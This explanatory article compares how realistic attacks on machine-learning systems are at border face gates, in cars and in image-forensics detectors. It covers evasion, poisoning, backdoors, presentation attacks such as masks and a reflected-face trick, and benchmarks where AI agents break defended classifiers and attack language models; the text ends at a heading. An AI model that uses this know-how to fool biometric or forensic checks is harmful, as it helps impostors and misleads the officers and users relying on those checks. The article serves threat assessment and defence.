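# How the deployment setting changes which attacks on machine learning are realistic: border checkpoints, open-road driving and image forensics

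## The three settings and the kinds of attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and how to prevent it. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one that recognises traffic signs, a developer collects many labelled pictures of signs and runs a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs match the labels. The resulting model can be very accurate, but people usually cannot work out why it gives the answers it does, as Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) stress in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Nobody can therefore be entirely sure that such a model works correctly, even when no one is attacking it.

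Research on attacks often treats a vision model by itself, as something that takes in a picture the attacker has changed and outputs a label. In use, the model works alongside sensors, software and people, which differ from one setting to another. Neural networks of much the same design work in passport gates with an officer watching, in cars on public roads, and on servers that score uploaded pictures as genuine or fake. An attacker can edit a picture file before uploading it to the server, but a traveller at a passport gate has no file to edit.

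### A face at a border gate

Automated border gates check whether the person in front of the camera is the person in the passport. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, describes the process in its non-binding *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015). The traveller puts an electronic passport on a reader. A chip in the passport stores the holder's photo, and the gate's software checks the digital signature on the chip's data to detect whether the photo was swapped after the passport was issued.

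The traveller then looks into a camera. Frontex asks for a resolution of at least 2 megapixels and recommends ten or more frames a second, with lamps built into the unit and direct sunlight kept out. Software finds the face in a frame, crops it and turns it until the eyes are level. It passes on an image of good enough quality, ideally with at least 90 pixels between the centres of the eyes. A face-recognition model converts the chip photo and the live image each into a list of numbers, and the software computes a similarity score from the two lists. If the score reaches a set threshold, the gate accepts the traveller.

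A low threshold lets more impostors through, and a high one turns away more rightful holders. In 2015 Frontex asked for a false accept rate (the share of impostors whom the system accepts) of 0.1% or less, with a false reject rate of no more than 5% at that setting. Good algorithms now do better, but the trade-off remains. By Frontex's definition, the false accept rate normally assumes passive impostors, who present somebody else's passport and show their own face, so it does not measure how often the system accepts impostors who actively try to fool it.

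The result goes to a monitoring station, and Frontex recommends that the officer there also see both images. Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* put the usual load at three to ten gates per officer, with an average of five, and rule out unsupervised gates. Other officers stand near the gates to handle exceptions and send travellers to a manual check. An officer is therefore always supervising, but has to divide their attention among several faces at once.

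### A stop sign on the road

A self-driving car, or one that assists a driver, takes in a continuous stream of images. As the car approaches a stop sign, its cameras record the sign many times a second, first as a few pixels and then larger. Many cars also use radar, or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. For each object it detects in a frame, a detection model outputs a box around the object, a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score.

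Tracking software links the detector's boxes from one frame to the next and estimates where each object is and how it is moving. If the detector misses a sign in one frame but finds it in the following ones, the miss may have no effect, and an object detected in only one frame may never become a track. Planning software then combines the tracks with a forecast of what other road users will do, and often a stored map, to choose a path and a speed. Control software turns that choice into steering and braking. Some newer systems use one large network to produce a path more or less directly from camera images, and in those the stages are hard to tell apart.

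An error at the start of this chain is dangerous only if it changes whether the car stops. With driver assistance, a person at the wheel is supposed to watch for such errors and correct them, while a driverless taxi has at most remote staff to do this.

### A file in a forensics tool

In image forensics, the input is an image file. Someone uploads a picture to a checking service, or a social media platform runs every new post through its own filter. The software decodes the file and either resizes it or cuts it into patches, and then a detector model scores how likely the picture is to be fake.

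A fake image may be one that a generator produced entirely, or a real photograph that somebody partly altered. Tools for finding alterations often return a map of suspect regions along with the score. Both kinds of detector rely on faint traces, such as statistical regularities that a generator leaves in the pixels, or noise in a pasted region that does not match the noise around it. Resizing an image or saving it again with stronger compression weakens these traces, and people routinely do both with no bad intent.

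Users act on the score in different ways. An analyst in a newsroom or a court case can weigh it together with where the picture came from and who sent it. A platform that handles millions of pictures a day may use it to label or remove posts automatically, with a person reviewing the decision only if someone appeals.

### The kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current reference for the names of attacks. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to make a system useless for everyone (a breach of availability), make it give particular wrong answers (integrity), or get confidential information out of it (privacy). The taxonomy lists five capabilities: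 control over the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs it receives in use, and query access, which means being able to submit inputs and receive answers. A sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels.

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong answer, from untargeted ones, in which any wrong answer will do. This distinction matters more in some settings than in others. An impostor at a passport gate has to match one particular photo, so only a targeted attack is useful. Somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign may not care what the model mistakes it for. A detector that only separates real images from fake ones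 can give just one wrong answer for each image, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds chosen examples to the training data, the developer trains on them without noticing, and the model then behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a wrong response that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one by poisoning, an attacker adds a small mark to some training pictures and gives them a chosen label, so the model learns to connect the mark with that label. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with a yellow sticky note. The poisoned model classifies it as a speed limit of 100 but classifies ordinary stop signs and speed limits correctly, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. This attack requires access to the training data and, later, to the scene or file where the trigger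 has to appear. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the weights or training code.

Model extraction means copying a model, exactly or approximately, from its outputs or from the device that holds it. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a privacy attack because it leaks confidential information about the model. They add that extraction is often a step toward another attack, since a good copy makes evasion much easier to prepare.

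#### Small changes, and changes in the world

The best-known evasion attacks alter a picture so slightly that people do not notice. If x is the picture, f the model and δ (delta) the change, the attacker's task is this:

find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. Under the most common measure, ε limits how far any pixel value may move. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8 steps.

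*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a University of Tübingen textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), explains the simplest way to find such a change. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the picture, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error. The attacker then changes every value by ε in the direction that increases the error, in a single step. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and brings the picture back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

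The limit ε is a rough stand-in for whether a person would notice the change. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel can count as a large change even though people can't see it, while a little noise on a clean, even surface counts as a small change but may be easy to see.

All of this assumes that the attacker can set pixel values. A digital attack does this by editing the data after the sensor has recorded it, or by editing a file directly. A physical attack changes objects, light or signals in the world before the sensor records them, for instance with a sticker on a sign or a printed pair of glasses. The formula fits physical attacks badly, because a sticker makes large changes to a few pixels and everybody can see it. The attacker also can't control the exact picture the camera will take, so the change has to work at different distances and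 angles, in different light, and despite the camera's flaws. Attackers handle this with a technique called expectation over transformation, in which they optimise the pattern over a range of simulated views instead of one picture.

Specialists in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their bodies, have their own terms for some of these attacks. A presentation attack shows the camera something false, such as a mask, a printed face or a screen. An injection attack is digital and replaces the camera's signal with false images. A morph is a face image blended from two people so that both match it, and it can enter a border system through a passport application, long before anyone reaches the gate. CEN (2025), the European standards body, names all three as risks in its specification for capturing faces and fingerprints. The two vocabularies overlap, since Vassilev and colleagues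 count it as evasion when people wear masks or play videos of somebody else to an identity check, although neither attack requires computing a gradient.

#### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The gradient method above is an example, because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's answers, or not even those. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between gray-box attacks, where the attacker might know the model's design but not its weights. Researchers often report white-box tests, which are useful to defenders as a worst case, so a high reported success rate may come from an attack made with full knowledge of the model.

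An attacker who can only query the model can still estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time and observing the score. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that a single step takes 120,001 queries for a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels. Newer methods need far fewer, typically under 1,000 for a whole attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Some need only the final label, not the score.

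The other way is to use a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker trains or downloads (called a "substitute model" in the NIST taxonomy). The attacker prepares a white-box attack on the surrogate and then tries it on the real target. This often works, a tendency called transfer. One explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's outputs. Others use several surrogates and never query the target before the attempt.

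### Four conditions

Mucsányi and colleagues argue that digital attacks are mostly not a real problem. Ordinary information security keeps outsiders away from the data stream between camera and model, and an intruder who reached it could simply change the model's output. People who query a model over the internet with doctored pictures harm only their own results. They think physical attacks deserve the attention instead, because attackers can get at objects in the world.

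This argument is strong for a camera wired into a locked cabinet, but it fails for a forensics tool. The attacker makes the file and submits it himself, so he has no data stream to break into, and his goal is a wrong verdict on his own picture. The disagreement is more about where the model is used than about algorithms, and four conditions describe how these settings differ.

*Control of the surroundings* refers to who decides the lighting, the background, the camera position and who may be present. *Contact with the input* refers to whether an attacker can touch the thing the sensor records or the recording itself.

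*Online update* is any change to a model or a stored reference made from data gathered during use. Vassilev and colleagues describe real poisoning incidents involving a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept updating on what outsiders sent them. At border gates, Frontex recommends comparing each live face with the photos from the last ten passports to measure the false accept rate, and adjusting the settings if that rate drifts. This only partly counts as online update, because data from use can change the threshold but not the model or the chip photo.

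*Query or ownership of the model* covers how often an attacker can submit an input, what the model returns, and whether he can buy or download the model and study it at home.

| Condition | Border gate | Car in open traffic | Image forensics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the surroundings | The border authority sets camera, lighting and barriers; an officer watches | No single party; weather, road signs and other people all vary | The operator runs the software; the sender chooses the picture and its history |
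| Contact with the input | Travellers bring their own face and passport; locked panels cover the electronics | Anyone near the road can reach objects and light; the car's wiring is closed to passers-by | The sender has the whole file |
| Online update | Model usually fixed between software versions; operators may adjust the threshold | Model usually fixed while driving; recordings from cars may feed later versions | Ranges from a fixed model to regular retraining on new pictures |
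| Query or ownership | The authority or its supplier holds the model; a traveller learns whether the gate opens | A buyer owns the car and the computer inside it | Ranges from a public website or free download to a private filter |

Each column stands for a range of deployments, and that range is changing. Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK's new contactless e-gates* (2026) reports that British airports have begun to install gates that eligible travellers pass without showing a passport, so the comparison photo has to come from somewhere other than the passport's chip. Kimery's *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (2026) reports that the US border agency wants to compare travellers' faces as they walk, at terminals where those in its Global Entry programme now have to stop and line up with a camera. The authority has less control over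 pose and lighting when travellers are moving.

X-ray screening of baggage is a second kind of checkpoint. The operator again owns the machine and the room. A model marks suspicious objects in the image, and a human screener looks at the result. But the traveller has much more control over what is scanned than at the face gate, because they pack the bag at home, with plenty of time, and so arrange everything the scanner will record.

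## How to judge whether an attack is realistic

A traveller who packs a bag at home has plenty of opportunity to prepare an attack on the X-ray scanner. Whether anyone would try it also depends on what they would gain, what they know about the model, how much money and effort the attack would take, and whether something simpler would work. Security specialists write such assumptions down in a threat model, a description of an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Researchers who agree that an attack works in the laboratory can still disagree about its threat model, and so about whether anyone would use it.

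### Why make tiny changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at the threat models behind research on defences. Well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives an ordinary picture that they did not choose, may change it only within the limit ε, and wins if the model's answer becomes wrong. Many of these papers gave security as their reason, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attacker would have to obey such rules. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

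| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture, with changes that nobody could notice even beside the original | No compelling example found |
| A given picture, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that people would take for a real input | Entering a guarded area in disguise when the cameras have your face on a banned list |
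| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, which still has to deliver its advertisement |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first row most closely matches the usual research rules, but they could find no convincing product or service to attack in that setting. Being hard to notice often helps an attacker, who can then deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping.

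A passport gate with an officer nearby belongs in the third row. The officer has not seen the traveller's undisguised face, so the disguise can change it a lot as long as the result passes for a real face. Without the officer, the gate belongs in the last row. Image forensics belongs in the second row if the sender needs one particular fake to pass, and in the fourth if any picture supporting the same false claim would do. Small changes make more sense here because large ones could spoil the fake, but the people who see it usually have no original to compare it with.

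The standard example of an attack on cars in this research was a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that making one takes skill and effort, and it may not work on the model the car actually uses. Anyone can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in storms, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

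This argument is convincing if the attacker only wants a crash at one junction. It is less convincing if the attacker wants human drivers to notice nothing, because a sign lying on the ground affects everybody and somebody will probably report it. At a checkpoint where an impostor has to match one particular person, Gilmer and colleagues expect the attacker to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard, over printed glasses that fool only the software.

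### Cost and the easier route

Berghoff and colleagues propose four criteria for assessing an attack: its goal, the knowledge it requires, its efficiency and the mitigations available. The goal includes the attacker's ultimate objective, such as travelling on somebody else's passport. They suggest rating the real-world impact as low, medium or high until better measures exist. They advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that as little as possible about the system is secret. An attacker who learns how a defence works can often adapt to it. Mitigations matter because they make an attack harder, but they also have drawbacks for the defender.

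The main measure of efficiency, in their view, is the cost of a successful attack. This depends on the overall effort, how far the attacker can automate the work, whether somebody has to be physically present, and whether the attack has to work outside a laboratory. An attack that needs a person on the spot and allows little automation is much more expensive, especially to repeat on a large scale.

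The effort and risk of each attempt differ greatly across the three settings. In image forensics, someone with a working program for disguising fake images can run it on thousands of files with almost no extra effort, and a failed upload usually has no consequences. At a border gate, someone has to travel there for every attempt, gets very few tries and risks arrest. Roadside attacks fall in between, because the attacker has to go there once, but an altered sign can stay up after they leave and affect every car that passes.

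Berghoff and colleagues expect a reasonable attacker to choose a conventional method if it achieves the same goal with fewer resources. A case from US airports shows how simple such a method can be. The Known Crewmember programme let airline staff skip ordinary passenger screening once a database check confirmed their employment, and some small airlines managed their staff lists through a website called FlyCASS. In 2024 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry reported that the site's login page was vulnerable to SQL injection, an old technique in which an attacker types database commands into a form. They logged in as an administrator of one airline and added a fictitious employee to its list of approved crew.

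The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport screening, responded that it did not rely on this database alone to verify crew members. The flaw may therefore not have been enough to get an impostor through. But exploiting it required no mask or knowledge of face recognition, and the researchers did it all from a computer.

Fixing a hole like this in a website may make a previously unrealistic attack realistic. Berghoff and colleagues warn that once the easier routes are closed, attackers may turn to methods they had ignored, including attacks on the AI system itself.

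The effort an attack takes is also hard to measure. Researchers often count queries, but this can be misleading. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a 2021 contest in which teams had to get ten phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords) past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners made the fewest queries, 320, but they were two specialists who finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. The runners-up made 343 queries. A person working alone came third with 608 queries and had finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries but had probably automated most of its work. Counting queries makes sense at a border gate, where each one requires a risky visit in person, but on a public website the attacker's working hours are likely to matter more.

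### What attackers do and what companies allow

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for evidence of sophisticated real-world attacks. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a commercial phishing detector that uses image classifiers to recognise company logos and login forms. Out of hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022, it marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. Of these, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had something cropped and 16 left out the company's name. An attacker can make all of these changes without computing a gradient. The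 researchers conclude that attackers use simple tricks because they work, though they admit that they can't prove how any particular page was made.

Their account of Facebook's spam defences gives another reason why attacks on a model alone may fail. A post has to pass checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a classifier processes its content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, and so doesn't know what to change. A border gate also has layers, since the passport's digital signature has to be valid and the officer has to accept the traveller.

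For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system that let third parties both access the model and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires. The share whose system gave third parties the access needed for black-box evasion was 34.6%. Outsiders could not access the training data in 71.6% of cases, but nearly half of the respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor.

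Respondents tended to allow outsiders either few or no queries, or an unlimited number. About 37% allowed none, roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed that many. The researchers therefore ask for more work on attacks that need very few queries, or that rely on transfer and need none.

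Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues presented this work in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), which also lists the reasons practitioners in an earlier survey gave for thinking evasion irrelevant. Some relied on access controls, some thought evasion did not apply to their use case, and some doubted that any attacker existed. An engineer can check the first two claims for a particular deployment, but the third is a guess about other people. The 2023 survey has a similar limit, because it records the access that staff across many industries know about, and someone who breaks in may find more.

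### When does a robust model pay?

Developers can make a model more robust, which here means harder to fool with evasion attacks. A common method is adversarial training, in which they generate attacks and train the model on them with the correct labels. The resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple cost model of this trade-off, which they first circulated in a 2023 preprint. It has five quantities:

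- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up, so its accuracy is A − z.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error on an attacker's input.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its expected cost per input is then

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

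They assume that no attack fools the robust model, but it still makes its usual share of mistakes on all inputs, including the attacker's. Its expected cost is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The robust model breaks even when the two costs are equal. Cancelling what they have in common leaves

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses through extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy at which the robust model is still worth having:

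z = pAcₐ / ((1 − p)cₙ + pcₐ)

(The simplified equation printed in the paper leaves out a z, so anyone checking the result should start from the full costs.)

Three cases show how the formula behaves when the ordinary model is 95% accurate (A = 0.95). The first is a worked example from Raff and colleagues. The numbers in the other two are illustrations, not estimates for a real system.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
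|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 0.95 percentage points |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | About 47.7 points |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 times | About 0.94 points |

In the first case, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. The threshold is almost the same in the third case, where attacks are 10,000 times rarer but each one does 10,000 times more damage. When attacks are rare, the threshold depends roughly on the product of their frequency and their relative damage, so a border authority can't dismiss an attack just because it hardly ever happens.

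In the second case, the formula implies that a model with 47.3% accuracy would be as good as the ordinary one, but no border authority would run a gate that was wrong more than half the time. It would look for another way to stop the attacks, such as adding officers, which the formula doesn't account for.

The formula also favors robust models by assuming that they stop every attack. If a robust model stopped only half, the acceptable loss in the first case would fall from 0.95 to about 0.48 points. The formula also leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one, and the savings over the model's working life have to cover this cost. Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build a robust model and to rely instead on cheaper measures, such as restricting who can submit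 inputs.

#### Which attacks deserve attention

Raff and colleagues then judge which attacks an average company should worry about:

| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Model extraction, or recovery of training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Data poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means that the attack could happen, but good defences exist that don't require a robust model. To prevent the recovery of training data, they recommend differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that the answers reveal little about any one person. They admit that this can only slow down the copying of a model, and argue mainly that a thief would find it easier to build their own. They overlook attackers who want a copy only to prepare an evasion attack, for which a rough copy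 may be enough.

Some researchers call white-box attacks impractical because someone who knows everything about a company's systems probably has easier ways to do harm. For example, a hospital intruder who wants to change a diagnosis can edit the patient's record instead of subtly altering the scan. These researchers also think companies can defend against poisoning by controlling who labels their data and going back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. These safeguards are less reassuring for a model that keeps learning from whatever outsiders send it.

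The values behind these verdicts are estimates. Raff and colleagues state that they come from each scenario "and our judgment" and apply to a generic company. They also name exceptions. Governments face hostile states with huge resources, banks offer attackers large rewards, and a successful supplier of models can expose all its customers at once. Robust models are also more useful where attackers have already stolen the model or its data, or where a company hands the model to users who can take it apart.

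The three settings in this comparison are closer to these exceptions than to the average company. A border gate is a government system. A car contains its model and belongs to its buyer, and anyone can download some forensic detectors. The judgment that white-box attacks are impractical therefore applies poorly to cars and published detectors, but it is more plausible for a gate whose model stays with the authority and its supplier.

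### Rare attacks or poor detection?

The cost model requires a value for p, which nobody knows. The small number of recorded attacks suggests that p is low, but successful attacks may go unnoticed. When an impostor gets through a gate, the system records a normal crossing, and when a fake image passes a detector, the result looks the same as it would for a genuine picture.

The phishing study would have missed really good evasion attacks. Its researchers looked only at pages on which the detector was uncertain, but such an attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but could not use the answers because they were spread so evenly around the middle of the scale.

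Investigators do uncover serious frauds against AI systems, and the methods are often simple. Raff and colleagues describe criminals who used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition, which didn't require computing a gradient, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Even without incident records, there are economic grounds to expect simple attacks, because attackers have little reason to pay for expertise while blurring a logo still works.

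Raff and colleagues also recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's decisions, which would put an upper limit on p. This works well for common attacks. But if n checks find no attack, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that attacks make up less than about 3/n of inputs. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million careful checks, and even that rate mattered in the third case above. The checkers would also have to recognise attacks, which is difficult from a picture of a well-made disguise alone.

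The lack of recorded attacks is fairly good evidence about phishing, where attackers make huge numbers of attempts and defenders see many of them. It is much weaker evidence about border gates, where one success may be all the attacker wants. In one respect it is better evidence about cars than about gates, because a crash prompts an investigation and a sticker used in the attack may still be on the sign.

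### AI agents as attack labour

The need for expertise has been one of the main obstacles to sophisticated attacks, and AI agents (language models that can write and run programs by themselves) are reducing how much of it an attacker needs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents could attack defended image classifiers. The benchmark includes 51 implementations of published defences, mostly messy research code, and 24 from a self-study course, which programmers had rewritten to be easy to understand. For each defence, an agent received the code and 1,000 images, which it had to alter within a fixed limit. It succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its original level.

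The agent first got the defended model to run, then rewrote the model where necessary so that a gradient could be computed, tried the single-step gradient attack, and finally extended the attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code, it completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, a success rate of 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research code. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

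The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published later in 2025 reports that a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research code. Those agents used models that are now well behind the best, so the figures are best read as a minimum. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining ideas from them.

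All of these agents had full access to their targets and worked entirely in software. Their results therefore apply most directly to image forensics, where an attacker may be able to download the detector and run an agent against it overnight. An agent can also help prepare a physical attack, for example by optimising a pattern over thousands of simulated views. But someone still has to print the pattern and fix it to a sign, or wear it in front of an officer. The agent doesn't reduce the risk of arrest or give an impostor more attempts at a border gate.

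Agents are also making conventional break-ins easier. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With standard defences switched off and a limit of two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the defences on reduced the success rate considerably, but not to zero. An attacker with such an agent might well use it to look for another flaw like the one in FlyCASS before using it to design a mask.

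## Fooling the live camera at a supervised checkpoint

Digital attacks make little sense at a border gate. The border authority owns the camera, the cable and the computer and keeps them locked away, and an intruder who could edit the pictures could just as well send the signal that opens the gate. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, make a related point: attackers of a deployed system typically control what the camera sees, but not the channel that carries the picture. Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, do list the links between the parts of a biometric system among its points of attack, but the defence they name is encryption, which is ordinary IT security. (On a phone the user owns the camera, so injection attacks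 are much more practical there.)

Radio interference might be an exception, because it could disturb a camera's signal without anyone opening the cabinet. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) studies this with faces on a laptop display instead of live people. An attacker at a border would also have to get the equipment close to the camera.

A traveller also cannot simply print a digital attack and wear it. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) found that changing a face's pixels by an average of 1.7 brightness steps was enough to fool the model. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, which would obscure such a small change. The traveller therefore needs larger changes, made with things they can wear, carry or show to the camera.

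### Impersonation and avoiding recognition

Whether a disguise works depends on what the checkpoint does with the face. In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2025) distinguish verification, which compares two images to check whether they show the same person, from identification, which looks for one face among many. A passport gate does verification. A watchlist search does identification, comparing the live face with every photo on a list of wanted people and raising an alarm if any similarity score reaches the threshold.

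Someone travelling on another person's passport needs a targeted attack, known here as impersonation. They must look enough like the passport photo to match it, or the gate stays shut and an officer comes over. Someone trying to get past a watchlist search only needs to look less like themselves, which researchers call dodging or obfuscation. Dodging is awkward for a wanted person who travels on their own passport, because make-up that hides them from the watchlist also makes them look less like their passport photo.

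Avoiding recognition is usually easier than impersonation, because many changes can stop you looking like yourself but few can make you look like a particular stranger. Hafemann and colleagues found the same asymmetry in software that checks handwritten signatures. It took little added noise to make the software reject a genuine signature, but making it accept a forgery often took enough noise for people to see.

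A long watchlist also helps the attacker. Suppose that the list has N photos and that each comparison wrongly matches an innocent traveller with probability f. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the chance of a false alarm for that traveller is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

which is roughly Nf when Nf is small. With 10,000 photos and an f of one in 100,000, nearly one innocent traveller in ten would set off an alarm. To reduce this to one in 1,000, the operator needs an f of one in ten million, and so a much higher threshold. But the higher the threshold, the less a wanted person has to change their face to stay below it.

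### Photos, screens and masks

The simplest presentation attack is to hold a printed photo of the passport holder up to the camera. A screen can instead show a video of the face blinking and moving, and a mask can reproduce its three-dimensional shape. None of these attacks requires knowledge of the model. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that found state-of-the-art face recognition highly vulnerable to attacks using T-shirts.

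Presentation attack detection is software, sometimes with extra sensors, meant to distinguish a live face from a fake one. It may check for the texture of paper, the fine noise patterns of a screen or natural blinking, or prompt the person to move. A depth sensor can detect that a photo or screen is flat. An infrared camera helps because many screens emit almost no infrared light. Masks are harder to detect because they have depth and move with the wearer's head.

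An international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates for these detectors:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector takes for genuine faces.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces that it takes for attacks.

Making the detector stricter lowers the share of attacks it misses (APCER) but raises the share of honest travellers it stops (BPCER). Suppose that 10,000 travellers use a row of gates in a day, one of them in a mask, and that the detector has an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 1%. It has a 95% chance of catching the mask, but it will also stop about 100 honest travellers. The officer then has to find one real attack among about 100 false alarms, and on most days there won't be an attack at all. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem exists wherever attacks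 are rare.

An impostor also has to get past the face matcher, so a gate's security doesn't depend on a low APCER alone. An impostor's bare face looks alive but doesn't match, and a photo of the passport holder, which matches very well, doesn't look alive. Testers therefore also report how often the whole system accepts an impostor who uses a given attack.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023) tested 82 software-only detection algorithms from 45 developers on nine kinds of attack. Some developers' algorithms could catch two or three kinds, but none caught them all. The algorithms worked from ordinary pictures or video, so the results are weak evidence about gates with depth or infrared sensors. They suggest that a buyer should ask for the error rate on each kind of attack, since a good average could hide a complete failure on masks.

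#### A reflected face

Newer attacks try to get past the matcher and the detector together. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, borrowed a Victorian stage trick called Pepper's ghost, in which a pane of glass reflects a hidden image towards the audience. They placed a tablet flat between the camera and the attacker's face, with a sheet of glass at about 45 degrees above it. The camera looked through the glass at the attacker and also picked up the reflection of the victim's face from the tablet. If R is the share of light that the glass reflects, then

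captured image = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × victim's face

R was only about 9%, so the tablet had to be bright compared with the attacker's face. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested 100 identities and report high impersonation rates on five open-source face matchers. The blended faces also got past three presentation attack detectors, with varying success.

The second result has a serious problem, because no live people took part in the experiment. The attackers' faces were photos on a laptop screen, and so were the "genuine" faces used for comparison. The detectors flagged fewer than 6.67% of these genuine samples as fake, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka take as a sign that using a screen did not distort the experiment. But a face on a laptop screen is itself a presentation attack, and a good detector should have rejected nearly all of them. These detectors accepted more than 93% of plain screen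 images, so it isn't surprising that they also accepted screen images with a reflection on top. The experiment is better evidence about the face matchers, though we still don't know how well the trick works on a real face under a gate's lamps.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka mainly have indoor security systems and kiosks in mind, where an intruder could bring the necessary tablet and sheet of glass in a laptop bag. At a border gate, the traveller would have to set them up in front of the camera without an officer noticing.

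### Glasses, hats, make-up and light

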